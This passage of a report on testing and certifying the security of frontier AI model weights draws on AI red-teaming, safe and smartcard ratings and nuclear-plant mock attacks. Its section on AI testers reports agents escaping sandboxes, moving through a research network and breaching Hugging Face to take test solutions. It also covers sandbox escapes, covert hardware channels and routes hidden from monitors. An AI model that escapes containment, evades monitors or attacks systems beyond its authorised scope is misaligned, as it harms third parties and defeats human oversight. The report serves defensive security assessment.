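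The proposal does not state how many person-years an OC5 test needs, and there is little evidence for choosing a number. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that developers might reject a very rigid standard, while a vague one would let them underfund a test and still claim to comply. Some of these researchers have ties to Irregular, which could sell such tests, so it would be better if other people set the minimum budget. The basic idea is still sound, because even a rough minimum would let a reader see that three weeks of work by four people was not an OC5 test.

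### AI systems as testers

Skilled people are scarce, and AI systems can now do some of their work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company used teams of its own models to attack the environments where it trains and evaluates frontier models. Diario TI reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration. Their goals included reaching an outside server and passing information between environments that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

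According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, escapes from virtual machines (software that separates a program from the computer it runs on) and hidden ways to communicate through hardware. They found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This wording does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that monitoring would have noticed. Diario TI reports that the agents did find ways to reach the internet, through internal services with limited outside connections. OpenAI used the discoveries to strengthen its defences, and the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on.

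OpenAI has since made this kind of test routine. It has reserved computing power for continuous attacks by its models and considers the results when deciding whether frontier training can go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) again describes teams of models that try to escape from the company's sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs them. OpenAI does not claim that the sandboxes are impossible to breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

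These tests are useful evidence about part of weight security. OpenAI tested whether a model inside a sandbox could get out, whereas a thief may start from a supplier or an employee's laptop and has to find the weight file and its keys as well as a way out. The agents also attacked copies of the real systems, which might not include an old account that someone forgot to close. The tests did not include bribing an engineer or following one through a door.

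A developer can run AI testers again after every change to its systems, which is a great advantage over a human team that visits once a year. But AI testers may overlook the same things as the AI systems that guard the company. Gekker and colleagues warn about this problem when AI agents approve each other's actions, because agents trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The same could happen if one family of models both attacks a network and monitors it.

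Outside testers could reduce this risk. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models, alongside its own staff, to test its defences. Cathedral's researchers bring different ideas about where to look, even though the models are the same. Most accounts of the earlier campaign by OpenAI's agents come from OpenAI. Public records of the flaws confirm some of that work, but they can't confirm that the defences now hold.

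### Keeping the testers contained

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents escaped their sandbox, moved through OpenAI's research network and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to solve the test, and took some of its solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told them to attack the company.

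Diario TI reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents. Signed permission from a developer and its suppliers does not cover an agent's attack on a third party's server. A human tester can read the contract and stop at the edge of the agreed scope, but an AI agent may not follow its instructions, so the developer needs barriers that work even then.

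According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used an internal software server in unexpected ways to communicate in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. They later escaped through another flaw in the same server. The earlier incidents were warnings, so the rules for an AI-run test should require a stop whenever agents use a system in a way nobody planned, even if they have done no damage.

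The safest arrangement is a network with no internet connection, which Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos recommended in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. OpenAI has moved towards this by training its frontier models without live internet access and giving them a stored collection of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But its staff still need some connections to run and monitor the experiments. The September escape happened after OpenAI had removed live access, and it began with one badly configured service. A test environment that relies on filters therefore also needs a reliable way to stop everything. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop the job. The output of its frontier research models also stops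 if the system that halts them becomes unavailable.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident against its improved monitoring. The Tribune reports that the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to intervene. However, OpenAI had improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a new one.

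Containment also makes a theft test less realistic. To prove that the weights can be stolen, someone has to send the dummy file across the live network to an outside server, and it would be reckless to give powerful hacking agents that connection. A developer can instead have AI agents search a sealed copy of the system for attack routes. The copy contains no real weights and no passwords that work anywhere else. Human testers can then try the most promising routes on the live system and see whether the real defenders notice.

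## What a test result proves

Suppose a red team spends three months trying to get a dummy weight file out of a developer's network. If the file reaches the team's server, a route exists, and the system does not keep out every attacker like these. This is true even if the developer had a perfect audit the week before and ten earlier teams failed. If the team fails, the test shows only that these people, with this much time and this starting point, did not find a route. A better team, or the same team with a fourth month, might have found one.

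A successful attack is weaker evidence against a security claim when the claim is hedged. RAND's SL3 describes a system that can "likely" thwart a criminal gang. If "likely" means that each attempt has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, a first attempt could succeed one time in five even if the claim were true, but three successes in three attempts would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice, the hedge doesn't help the developer for long, because once someone has written down the route, other attackers can probably repeat it until the developer closes it.

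### Claims that no observation can refute

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that people can observe insecurity, by watching an attack succeed, but can't observe security, because it concerns the future. A system that has survived so far may not yet have faced an attacker able to break it. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't prove the password was secure, so it doesn't refute anyone who calls it insecure.

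A single theft can therefore refute the claim that a control is enough to keep thieves out, but no observation can refute the claim that a system without that control is insecure. Refuting the second claim would require finding a system that lacks the control and is secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. People can add controls to a list after new attacks, but no event can show that a control never belonged there. If 40 of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set did nothing, years of experience would not reveal which 40.

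The weaker claim that a control improves security is also hard to test. If developers with and without the control suffer equally few thefts, its defenders can answer that it is a second line of defence. Herley points out that lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Defenders can also answer that attackers found an easier route, or that thefts are too rare for a fair comparison. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defence works, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

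Herley's solution is to make a security claim testable by stating a time limit or the conditions under which people should see a difference. Naming the attacker helps in a similar way. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2016 blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* objected that security is a matter of degree and that one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" A developer could replace the untestable claim "Our weights are secure" with "Ten experienced testers who start with a researcher's account will not get a one-terabyte dummy file out within twelve weeks", which a single success would refute. The developer has to fix the conditions beforehand. Herley warns against phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which can be reinterpreted to excuse any result.

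*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. In a test of whether model weights can be stolen, each successful theft would force the developer to make a narrower claim or build a stronger defence, and the next team would then try to break the new claim or defence.

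A developer could test single controls in the same way. On a copy of its system, testers could repeatedly play a bribed engineer, with the second approval switched on for some attempts and off for others. If they got the file out equally often over enough attempts, the second approval probably doesn't help against that attack. Standards writers would then have a reason to drop or rewrite the control, which they almost never get from ordinary operation.

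Herley's argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. But a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights, so years without a known theft are poor evidence of security. Tests avoid this problem because the testers report when they succeed.

### Counting failed attacks

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has never gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that such an operation can still carry risk. If more than 30 patients have had the operation, all without complications, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk of a complication is about 3 divided by the number of patients.

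There are never that many red-team tests, so an assessor needs the exact version, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives for small medical trials. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

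*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The second row means that three failed attempts cannot rule out a success rate of 63 per cent, because at that rate three attempts in a row would still all fail about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate is probably 63 per cent.

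An attempt here means a whole campaign, each with the same kind of team, starting position and target. If a team sends 59 phishing emails without getting a password, the result shows something about how well staff resist phishing but very little about whether the weights can be stolen. At $1 million each, RAND's budget limit for a criminal gang, 59 campaigns would cost $59 million. A developer that ran one a year would replace every machine and most of its staff long before the 59th, so the campaigns would not all have the same target.

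Real tests also violate the formula's assumptions. If one company runs all ten campaigns with the same tools and habits, each team will tend to miss what the others missed. In the extreme case, the later campaigns only repeat the first, and the bound after ten failures is 95 per cent rather than 26 per cent. Fixing something after every test makes the developer safer, but the next team then attacks a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

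Even 5 per cent is not a comfortable figure for something a thief only has to steal once, because attackers can keep trying.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the search was, and how many people were studied for how long. Both questions also apply to red teams. A team that never got past the login page and a team that spent two months next to the weight storage may each report "no theft", but the second had many more chances to find a flaw in the storage.

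The bound also ignores whatever else the assessor knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should combine a run of zeros with their earlier information. Suppose an assessor knows of ten comparable tests at similar companies and counts them equally with the three failures at this one. If eight of the ten succeeded, she would estimate the next attempt's chance of success at 8 out of 13, or 62 per cent. If only two succeeded, her estimate would be 2 out of 13, or 15 per cent. Hardly anyone has published earlier tests for model weights, so two honest assessors could start from very different assumptions. A report should give the plain count and the bound first, and any estimate that relies on judgement separately.

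### A thief with a thousand times the budget

The strongest class of attacker that RAND defines can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. Suppose a developer has survived a $1 million test and wants to know what the result implies about such an attacker.

The richer attacker's simplest option is to buy the same attack a thousand times. If each attempt had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The total would stay below 5 per cent only if each attempt had less than about a 0.005 per cent chance. Establishing that would take some 58,000 failed tests, by the formula above, and cost $58 billion.

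A real state would not spend its money this way, which makes the low-budget test even less informative. A test is evidence about a defence only if a weaker defence could have changed the result, and a low-budget test cannot meet that condition for attacks with a high minimum cost. Suppose that altering a chip at the factory costs at least $50 million. A team with $1 million cannot attempt it, and will fail whether the developer's defence against altered chips is excellent or missing.

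### Estimating what nobody found

A team that extracts the weights has found one attack path and usually notes several more. The developer can close those paths, and can roughly estimate how many remain by having two teams work separately.

Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries marks. Suppose the first team finds 12 attack paths and the second finds 10, of which 4 are also on the first team's list. The second team found a third of the first team's paths. If it found a third of all paths, its 10 imply a total of 30:

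12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Between them, the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different paths, which leaves 12 that neither found.

The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Paths found by both teams | Estimated total | Different paths found | Estimated number unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

With numbers this small, one lucky discovery can change the estimate a lot. So can the decision whether to count two findings as the same path, for instance when both teams used the backup system but through different accounts. Someone should set the rule for counting before the teams hand in their lists.

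The method also assumes that the teams search independently and that every path is equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Most testers try old passwords and unpatched servers first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, a system might have 60 paths, 15 easy and 45 hard, with each team having a 60 per cent chance of finding each easy path and a 4 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team would find about 11 paths, and they would share between five and six. The formula would then give a total of about 21, leaving 5 still to be found, when the real number is 44.

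A developer can reduce this error by hiring teams with different backgrounds, perhaps one that specialises in cloud systems and another in buildings and people, and by not showing the second team the first team's report. But if the specialities don't overlap at all, the teams will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. The developer must also keep the system unchanged until both teams have finished, or have them work on identical copies. The estimate still covers only paths that teams of this kind could find, so the 30 don't include a chip flaw that takes a specialised laboratory to discover.

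A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that few paths remain. A high estimate is more useful, because a developer with an estimated 40 paths has good reason to redesign the system rather than just repair the 20 on the list.

### Safes rated in minutes

Manufacturers have long sold safes rated by how much effort it takes to break into them. The American example is ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687. Its classes include TL-15 and TL-30, for attacks with tools, and TRTL-30, which adds cutting torches. According to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, the number in each class name is how many minutes of net working time the safe must resist.

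Dean Safe, another seller, explains that the clock runs only while a tool is attacking the safe and stops when the testers change a broken drill bit. An attack with fifteen minutes of net working time therefore lasts longer than fifteen minutes. The manufacturer American Security Safes, in *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, describes a TL-30 test as two testers having 30 minutes to reach the contents. In a plain TL-15 or TL-30 test, the testers attack only the door and front face. A rating that ends in "X6" covers the other sides too.

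The European standard, EN 1143-1, goes further and gives different tools different weights. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which calculates resistance as

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + the sum of the basic values,

where *t* is the working time in minutes and *c* is the highest coefficient among the tools used. A tool's coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes a burglar easier to detect. Its basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and use.

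Suppose testers use a powerful building hammer, which has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, and one heavy chisel with a basic value of 4. After 12 minutes they have made a hole about as wide as a hand. The safe scores 12 × 10 + 25 + 4 = 149 resistance units. For a hole of that size, Grade IV requires 120 units and Grade V requires 180, so this safe can reach Grade IV at most. If the testers had needed only a small, quiet hand tool with a coefficient of 5 and no basic value, the same 12 minutes would have scored 60, which is too low even for Grade III. The formula gives a lower score in this case because a safe that yields to a quiet tool is worse than one that yields only to a loud one.

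Tests of weight security could use that idea. If the only route by which testers got the weights out set off three alarms, the developer should get more credit than if nobody had noticed anything, provided someone was there to respond to the alarms.

EN 1143-1 also makes fairly modest claims about its results. The testers receive the technical drawings and choose the attack they expect to give the lowest score. The standard nevertheless acknowledges that results depend on the team's skill, and that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests. It forbids the testers to pick the lock, because locks have their own standard, and it recommends that each report state that the results relate only to the sample tested. The grade does not cover how well the owner protects the combination.

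### Points for attacking a smartcard

Smartcards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, are closer to model weights because they protect secrets against technical attack. Laboratories test them under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Its web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* lists version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

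The laboratory scores each attack it finds twice, once for the effort of working it out and once for the effort of repeating it on another card with written instructions. In this invented example, the points come from the official tables:

| Factor | Working out the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
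| Knowledge of the design | Documents shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Cards needed | Between 10 and 29 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, such as a laser workstation | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | None | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The sum is 24. A card whose lowest-scoring working attack gets 21 to 24 points resists attackers with "Enhanced-Basic" potential. Resistance to "Moderate" potential starts at 25 points and to "High" at 31. A score of 15 or less gets no rating.

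If the chip's maker had kept the design documents within a few small teams on protected premises, the chip would have scored 4 points instead of 2 for the knowledge an attack requires. The same chip would then total 26, a rating of Moderate. Part of the score therefore depends on how well the maker keeps its secrets, which the laboratory relies on a site audit to assess.

Two of the rules would suit tests of weight security well. Evaluators may ask for special samples with some protections switched off or with keys they already know, much as red teams receive leg-ups such as a password. They then calculate the score both with and without this help, and the lower result normally counts. A red-team report could do the same by estimating what a real thief would have spent to get each leg-up.

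The other rule lets an evaluator rate an attack as taking longer than four months, even though ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, if measurements and not just intuition support the extrapolation. For example, if testers move 10 gigabytes of a dummy file out in one day without being noticed, an assessor can reasonably estimate 100 days for a terabyte, provided the defenders would still not notice. If the testers found no way in, the assessor has no measurement to extrapolate from.

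The scale would not suit weights, because it gives points for having to repeat the attack on each new card. ENISA gives no points for repetition when the first attack reveals a master key shared by all the cards. Stolen weights are similar, since the first successful attack gives the thief everything. Without the second column, the example above would fall from 24 points to 14, below the lowest rating. A scale for weights would need its own bands, and nobody has the years of comparable attacks needed to set them.

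Some schemes fix the laboratory's effort in advance instead of estimating how much effort an attacker would need. PSA Certified (2024), which evaluates security components in chips for connected devices, describes its evaluation as "fixed time". This makes the cost predictable for manufacturers and the results easier to compare, but a buyer learns only that the chip withstood the laboratory's attacks for the time allowed.

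### Bounty prices

A market might measure the effort needed to steal weights better than a committee's table. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report a security flaw. A developer could similarly offer $1 million to the first person who steals a dummy weight file. If nobody claimed the reward, outsiders might take that as a sign that theft costs more than $1 million.

If someone claims the $1 million reward, they presumably expected to spend less than that, so a thief could probably succeed for less than $1 million too. An unclaimed reward is much harder to interpret, because it could stand for years without anyone making a serious effort. A researcher who thinks she has a 2 per cent chance of winning should value the attempt at $20,000, which might pay for a few weeks of work, or at less if she expects rivals to get there first.

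Someone who finds a way to steal the weights might also sell it to a government or a criminal for more than the bounty. Nevo estimates that direct access to the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any bounty a developer is likely to offer. Bounty rules also normally forbid bribing staff or breaking into buildings, so the size of the bounty doesn't measure how well the weights are protected against those methods.

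A bounty costs little and attracts people whom a testing company would never have hired. A developer could make an unclaimed bounty more informative by publishing how many people signed up and how many hours they reported. It could also raise the reward in steps. If nobody claimed the prize at $100,000 but someone collected it soon after it reached $500,000, outsiders would have a rough price for one successful attack under those rules at that time.

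### From a safe to a company

When testers destroy one safe, the result applies for years to the thousand others a factory can make like it, because each will be about as strong as the sample. A test of a frontier developer covers only that company, which changes every day as it hires engineers, opens data centres and gives contractors temporary accounts. If a team tries and fails to steal the weights in March, the result may not fully apply to the company in June.

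Product evaluations also exclude much of what a thief of weights would try. A TU Graz lecture, *Implementation attacks* (2024), contrasts formal evaluations with attacks by any means, in which the attacker can deceive the user, exploit a bad configuration, or break into the site where the device is made. Its example of such an attack is a 2010 report that the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, had hacked Germany's identity card. A formal evaluation defines the user's behaviour, the configuration and the production site beforehand, and the laboratory attacks what is left.

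These definitions are reasonable for a card, because the manufacturer can't control what the holder does. At a developer, the users and the configuration are part of what needs protecting, so an evaluation that assumed "engineers follow the access policy" would leave out the bribed engineer and the forgotten checkpoint.

The ratings do carry over, however, to the parts of a developer's security that are products. A laboratory can attack an accelerator's memory protection or an encryption device just as it attacks a smartcard. The door of a room that holds encryption keys can have a grade under EN 1143-1. A hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way on every unit of the same product model. The developer still has to show that it installed the rated product in the tested configuration and that attackers cannot bypass it.

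For the rest of the organisation, the factors in the smartcard table can still describe a test, even without the points. A developer could report that six testers with cloud and hardware expertise worked for twelve weeks in the spring of 2026, with the full design documents and a researcher's account to start from. The report could add that they received one administrator's password in week seven, read the names of the weight files in week nine, and never moved any part of the dummy file out. One such campaign gives a statistical upper bound of 95 per cent on the probability of theft, so a customer can't calculate that probability from the report. But the customer can compare the report with a rival's, in which two people worked for ten days from the public internet, and see which company faced the harder test.

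## Combining controls and tests in one certificate

A customer who compares reports from two twelve-week test attacks still won't know whether either developer vets its engineers or checks its chips, because no team can test that in the time available. An audit can cover vetting and chip checks, but an auditor may pass every control and still miss a way to steal the weights through gaps between controls. US nuclear power plants undergo both audits and mock attacks under one regulatory regime, and the regulator publishes some of the results.

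### Inspections and mock attacks at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, starts from a "design-basis threat", a description of the attackers every plant must be able to stop, including their equipment and tactics. This description serves much the same purpose as RAND's attacker classes. Each plant needs guards, barriers, alarms and access rules that match the threat, and inspectors check them. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors carried out 162 security inspections in 2025. Of the 61 problems they found at power plants, 41 concerned cybersecurity.

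The NRC also runs mock attacks at each plant every three years. According to NRC staff, inspectors first spend a week touring the site, assessing its defence plan and talking through attacks on a tabletop model. They then write scenarios to test possible weak points. Two weeks later, a mock adversary force carries out the attack with laser equipment in place of live weapons. It tries to "destroy" a target set, a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. A second team of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

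The inspections therefore help the attackers decide where to strike. NRC staff report that even after two decades, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. An assessor of model weights could likewise give the red team the auditor's list of exceptions, such as the three engineers who can approve their own requests, and then have the auditor re-examine any control that the red team got past.

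### What happens when a plant fails

In 2025, the NRC ran 33 exercises during 18 inspections and rated 30 of them effective. Two were ineffective, which means that the attackers destroyed a complete target set. In one marginal exercise, they destroyed part of a set before the guards stopped them. The number of ineffective exercises has stayed low for years:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
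|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Plants used to do much worse. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised the NRC's security rules for decades. His *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, although owners had strengthened their security beforehand. He accepts that performance has improved greatly since then, and puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year. The NRC's counts average one failure a year, or about 6 per cent if other years had as many inspections as 2025.

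After a failure, the plant takes temporary measures while it works out a permanent repair. In a case GAO described in 2006, attackers entered one site's protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had "shot" them first. The site's security had looked impressive, with cameras, bullet-resistant guard posts and rows of concrete blocks, much like other plants. The NRC's inspectors stayed until the owner had installed more equipment, and the agency ordered a second test. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements in the next six months, and the site's defense was then adequate.

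The formal penalty is mild. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "Green" finding, the lowest of the NRC's four grades, meaning very low significance. An outsider who saw only the grades could not tell a plant that lost a whole target set from one with a minor paperwork problem. A certificate for weights should therefore report what the attackers achieved alongside any grade.

### Advance notice and artificial conditions

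GAO found that plants learned the date of their test 8 to 12 weeks ahead. In the exercises GAO watched, the day and night attacks followed the same schedule each time, and attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began. During a safety check at one site, an employee made gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets to the guards. Another site used volunteers with no security background as referees.

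NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says advance notice is necessary for safety and for organising two sets of guards. NRC officials told GAO that the mock attackers sometimes wait longer before they strike, and that the agency had revised the safety checks to reveal less. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* describes later steps, including the use of computer simulation to make tabletop drills more realistic. Testers of model weight security can avoid some of these problems, because a secret attack on a computer network doesn't put armed people in danger.

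GAO also noticed that an exercise ends as soon as the guards win, so if they stop the attackers at the fence, nobody learns whether the inner defences work. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, suggested letting attackers continue through each layer. In a weight test, giving testers a leg-up when they get stuck serves the same purpose.

Critics also objected that, for a time, the security company Wackenhut both guarded about half the country's nuclear plants and supplied the mock attackers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) concluded that the company had taken reasonable precautions, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation between guards and attackers. It also found that NRC inspectors seemed able to detect irregularities. The NRC still relies on attackers managed by the industry and supervised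 by NRC inspectors and military advisers.

The plants are about to gain more control over their own tests. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposes letting operators write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and no longer treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. It argues that time-outs and simulated weapons can distort results, and that labels such as "ineffective" encourage disputes about winning and losing. It acknowledges that people might see the oversight as less independent.

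The commissioners approved both changes in April and went further than the staff had asked. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will stop running attacks after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead watch the operator conduct one exercise. Lyman calls this legally dubious because a 2005 law requires the NRC to evaluate plants with mock attacks at least every three years and to limit conflicts of interest. The NRC defends letting operators take part in writing scenarios by saying that it can still review and approve them. That partly answers the objection for the present cycle, but it doesn't show that operators will attack themselves as hard as the NRC did once they run the exercise.

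### An argument for one claim

A nuclear plant's record shows that it has the required measures and whether attackers got through. To certify the security of model weights, an assessor has to show how such facts support a conclusion. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a written argument that states a claim, the reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason and the remaining doubts.

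Take the claim that an OC3 attacker would probably fail to copy the weights of one named model. The assessor first has to define the words. "OC3" can mean ten experienced professionals with six months and $1 million, or one employee with significant access. "Probably fail" can mean at most a 20 per cent chance of success, the top of the lowest band in RAND's scores. She then needs reasons that together cover every kind of route:

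| Reason | Evidence from audit | Evidence from attack tests | Engineering analysis | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | Inventory compared with training logs and backups | Auditors find a dummy checkpoint hidden from them | Map of every system that can write out a checkpoint | Nobody keeps a copy on a machine outside the search |
| A stolen staff login does not lead to the weights | Access lists and patch records | Twelve-week attack from a researcher's account | Laboratory results on the accelerators' memory protection | Criminals know no flaw that the testers missed |
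| One dishonest employee cannot copy them alone | Every release of weights matched to an approval | An engineer follows the testers' instructions | Proof that no single person can rebuild the key | A second employee refuses a bribe |
| A supplier's staff cannot copy them | The supplier's own audit report | Attack from a contractor's account | Check that the supplier never holds an unencrypted copy | The supplier's auditor was thorough |
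| A thief who reaches the file cannot get it out in time | Records of physical media leaving the site | Timed transfer of a full-size dummy | File size divided by the capped rate | Defenders react as fast on a holiday as in the test |

No column is enough alone. The red team can show that a stolen login didn't help it, but it can't confirm that the inventory is complete. The auditor can match every approval to a release, but she can't tell from the log how an engineer would behave if a criminal were directing him. The transfer-time calculation depends on an audit to show that the cap is installed and a test to show that it can't be bypassed.

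To reach the 20 per cent figure, the assessor can estimate the chance of success by each kind of route. Suppose her estimates, after allowing for the defences against moving the file out, are 6 per cent for a stolen login, 7 per cent for a dishonest employee, 3 per cent for a supplier and 2 per cent for a forgotten copy. The chance that at least one works cannot exceed their sum:

6 + 7 + 3 + 2 = 18 per cent.

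This holds whether or not the routes are independent, so adding the estimates is a cautious way to combine them. The estimates are judgements, because no affordable number of tests could establish them, but their sum shows which doubts matter. If the auditors fail to find the hidden checkpoint, the assessor might raise the last estimate from 2 to 10 per cent. The sum would then be 26 per cent, and she could no longer support the claim, however well the red team's test went.

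She should also look for three kinds of doubt. New evidence may contradict a reason, as when a tester copies the file with only one person's approval. The existing evidence may be weaker than it seemed, perhaps because none of the testers understood the training software. The most awkward possibility is that all five reasons are true but the claim is still false, because a thief has a kind of route that nobody listed. A second assessor, who didn't write the argument, should spend some time looking for such a route.

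### How sure the assessor is

Two assessors could make the same claim after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on assumptions and on what the company tells them, and their conclusions extend from mainly one system to the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

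The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommends that level as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It recommends that the most advanced developers aim for AAL-2 in the near term, which requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them feasible.

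RAND's levels describe the strength of the attacker, whereas these levels describe how far to trust the assessor, so an assessor with excellent access could be almost certain that a developer's security is poor. In the worked claim, an assessor with little access might accept the developer's inventory of copies, whereas one with more would search the storage systems herself. Ruling out a copy that the developer had deliberately hidden is much harder, so today's certificates should list the developer's honesty among their assumptions.

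The AAL scale covers safety as well as security, and nobody has calibrated it against actual thefts. A certificate that gives only "SL3 at AAL-2" would still be too brief, but it would be more informative than one that gives only "SL3".

### From SL2 to SL5

The stronger the attacker in the claim, the smaller the part of the attack that testers can imitate, so the balance of evidence has to change:

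| Level | What testers can imitate | What should carry most of the argument | Main assumption left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Almost the whole attack by one professional | Repeated attack tests, with an audit of basic controls | The testers were typical of such attackers |
| SL3 | Much of a gang's attack, and an insider who cooperates | Audit and attack tests about equally | Staff who were not tested would resist bribes |
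| SL4 | Separate parts of a 100-person operation | Engineering analysis and deep audits, with government-backed tests | The parts reveal how the whole would go |
| SL5 | Small pieces, from a very generous starting position | Physical isolation and verified hardware, with government testers and vetting | No state has a method unknown to the assessors |

At SL2, the attacker has several weeks and $10,000, so a developer could pay for ten full imitations of the attack. If all ten failed, the result would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, by the previous section's formula, but it would be direct evidence about the claim. At SL5, where testers never have most of the attacker's means, a developer should keep testing mainly because a test can still show that the claim is wrong.

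Analysis that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill replaces the missing tests. If a network has no outside connection, or if a mathematical proof shows that a chip's firmware never releases an unencrypted key, a larger budget for ordinary hacking doesn't help the attacker. These arguments fail if the built system differs from the design, so auditors have to follow the equipment from factory to rack. The technology is also immature. Gekker and colleagues list formal verification and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among the ten most important things the field still has to develop.

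Governments can supply some of what private assessors lack. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes, even if no law sets security standards. Of their three certification schemes, only the government-enforced one is explicitly meant to protect against states.

The nuclear regime gives no precedent for SL5. The design-basis threat set by its commissioners excludes attacks by an "enemy of the United States" and attacks that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop. A developer that seeks SL5 is asking an assessor to certify that a private company can withstand a foreign state's top-priority operations. No assessor should do so without evidence from people who know how such states operate, and today those people mostly work for governments.

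### Wording for a certificate

A certificate for the worked claim might read as follows. The details are invented.

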